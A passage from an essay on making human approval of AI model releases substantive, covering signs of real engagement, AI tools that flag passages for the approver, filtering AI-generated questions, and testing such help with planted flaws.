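- The company moved a launch date that it had already announced to customers.
- The approver caught flaws in seeded tests that nobody had warned them about.
- In an unannounced conversation, the approver can explain which result worried them most and what would have made them refuse.

All of these indicators can be faked. A team could rerun a test that it knows the model will pass, and a fluent approver could talk convincingly about a summary. But faking them takes more effort than generating text, and faking some of them requires other people to cooperate.

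AI can also make a review more substantive. In Review 17, an AI system could have listed the model version used in each test and compared the list with the developer's rules. Suppose it flagged 15 passages of 400 words each. The approver could have read those 6,000 words in about 25 minutes, leaving 65 minutes to question the team and look at the test records. Without help, the approver might have spent all 90 minutes on the wrong quarter of the submission.

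This works only if the system flags the right passages, and AI reviewers have missed most of the concerns that people raised about instruction files. Filtering the output can improve it. Bhati describes a system at Meta that generated software tests and rejected those that didn't run, didn't pass reliably or didn't check additional code. In one evaluation, only 25% of the generated tests checked additional code. Engineers accepted 73% of the system's recommendations, which had already passed the filter. A developer could similarly discard AI-written questions that the submission already answers, or whose answers couldn't affect the decision under its rules.

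The record should state which questions came from an AI system, which of those the approver dismissed, and why. A colleague can check a reason like "Dismissed: the earlier version appears only in the appendix on training, and the test log for section 7 lists the release version." To test whether the AI system helps, the developer could plant flaws in comparable submissions, have approvers review some with the system and some without, and compare how often they catch the flaws and how often they raise false alarms.
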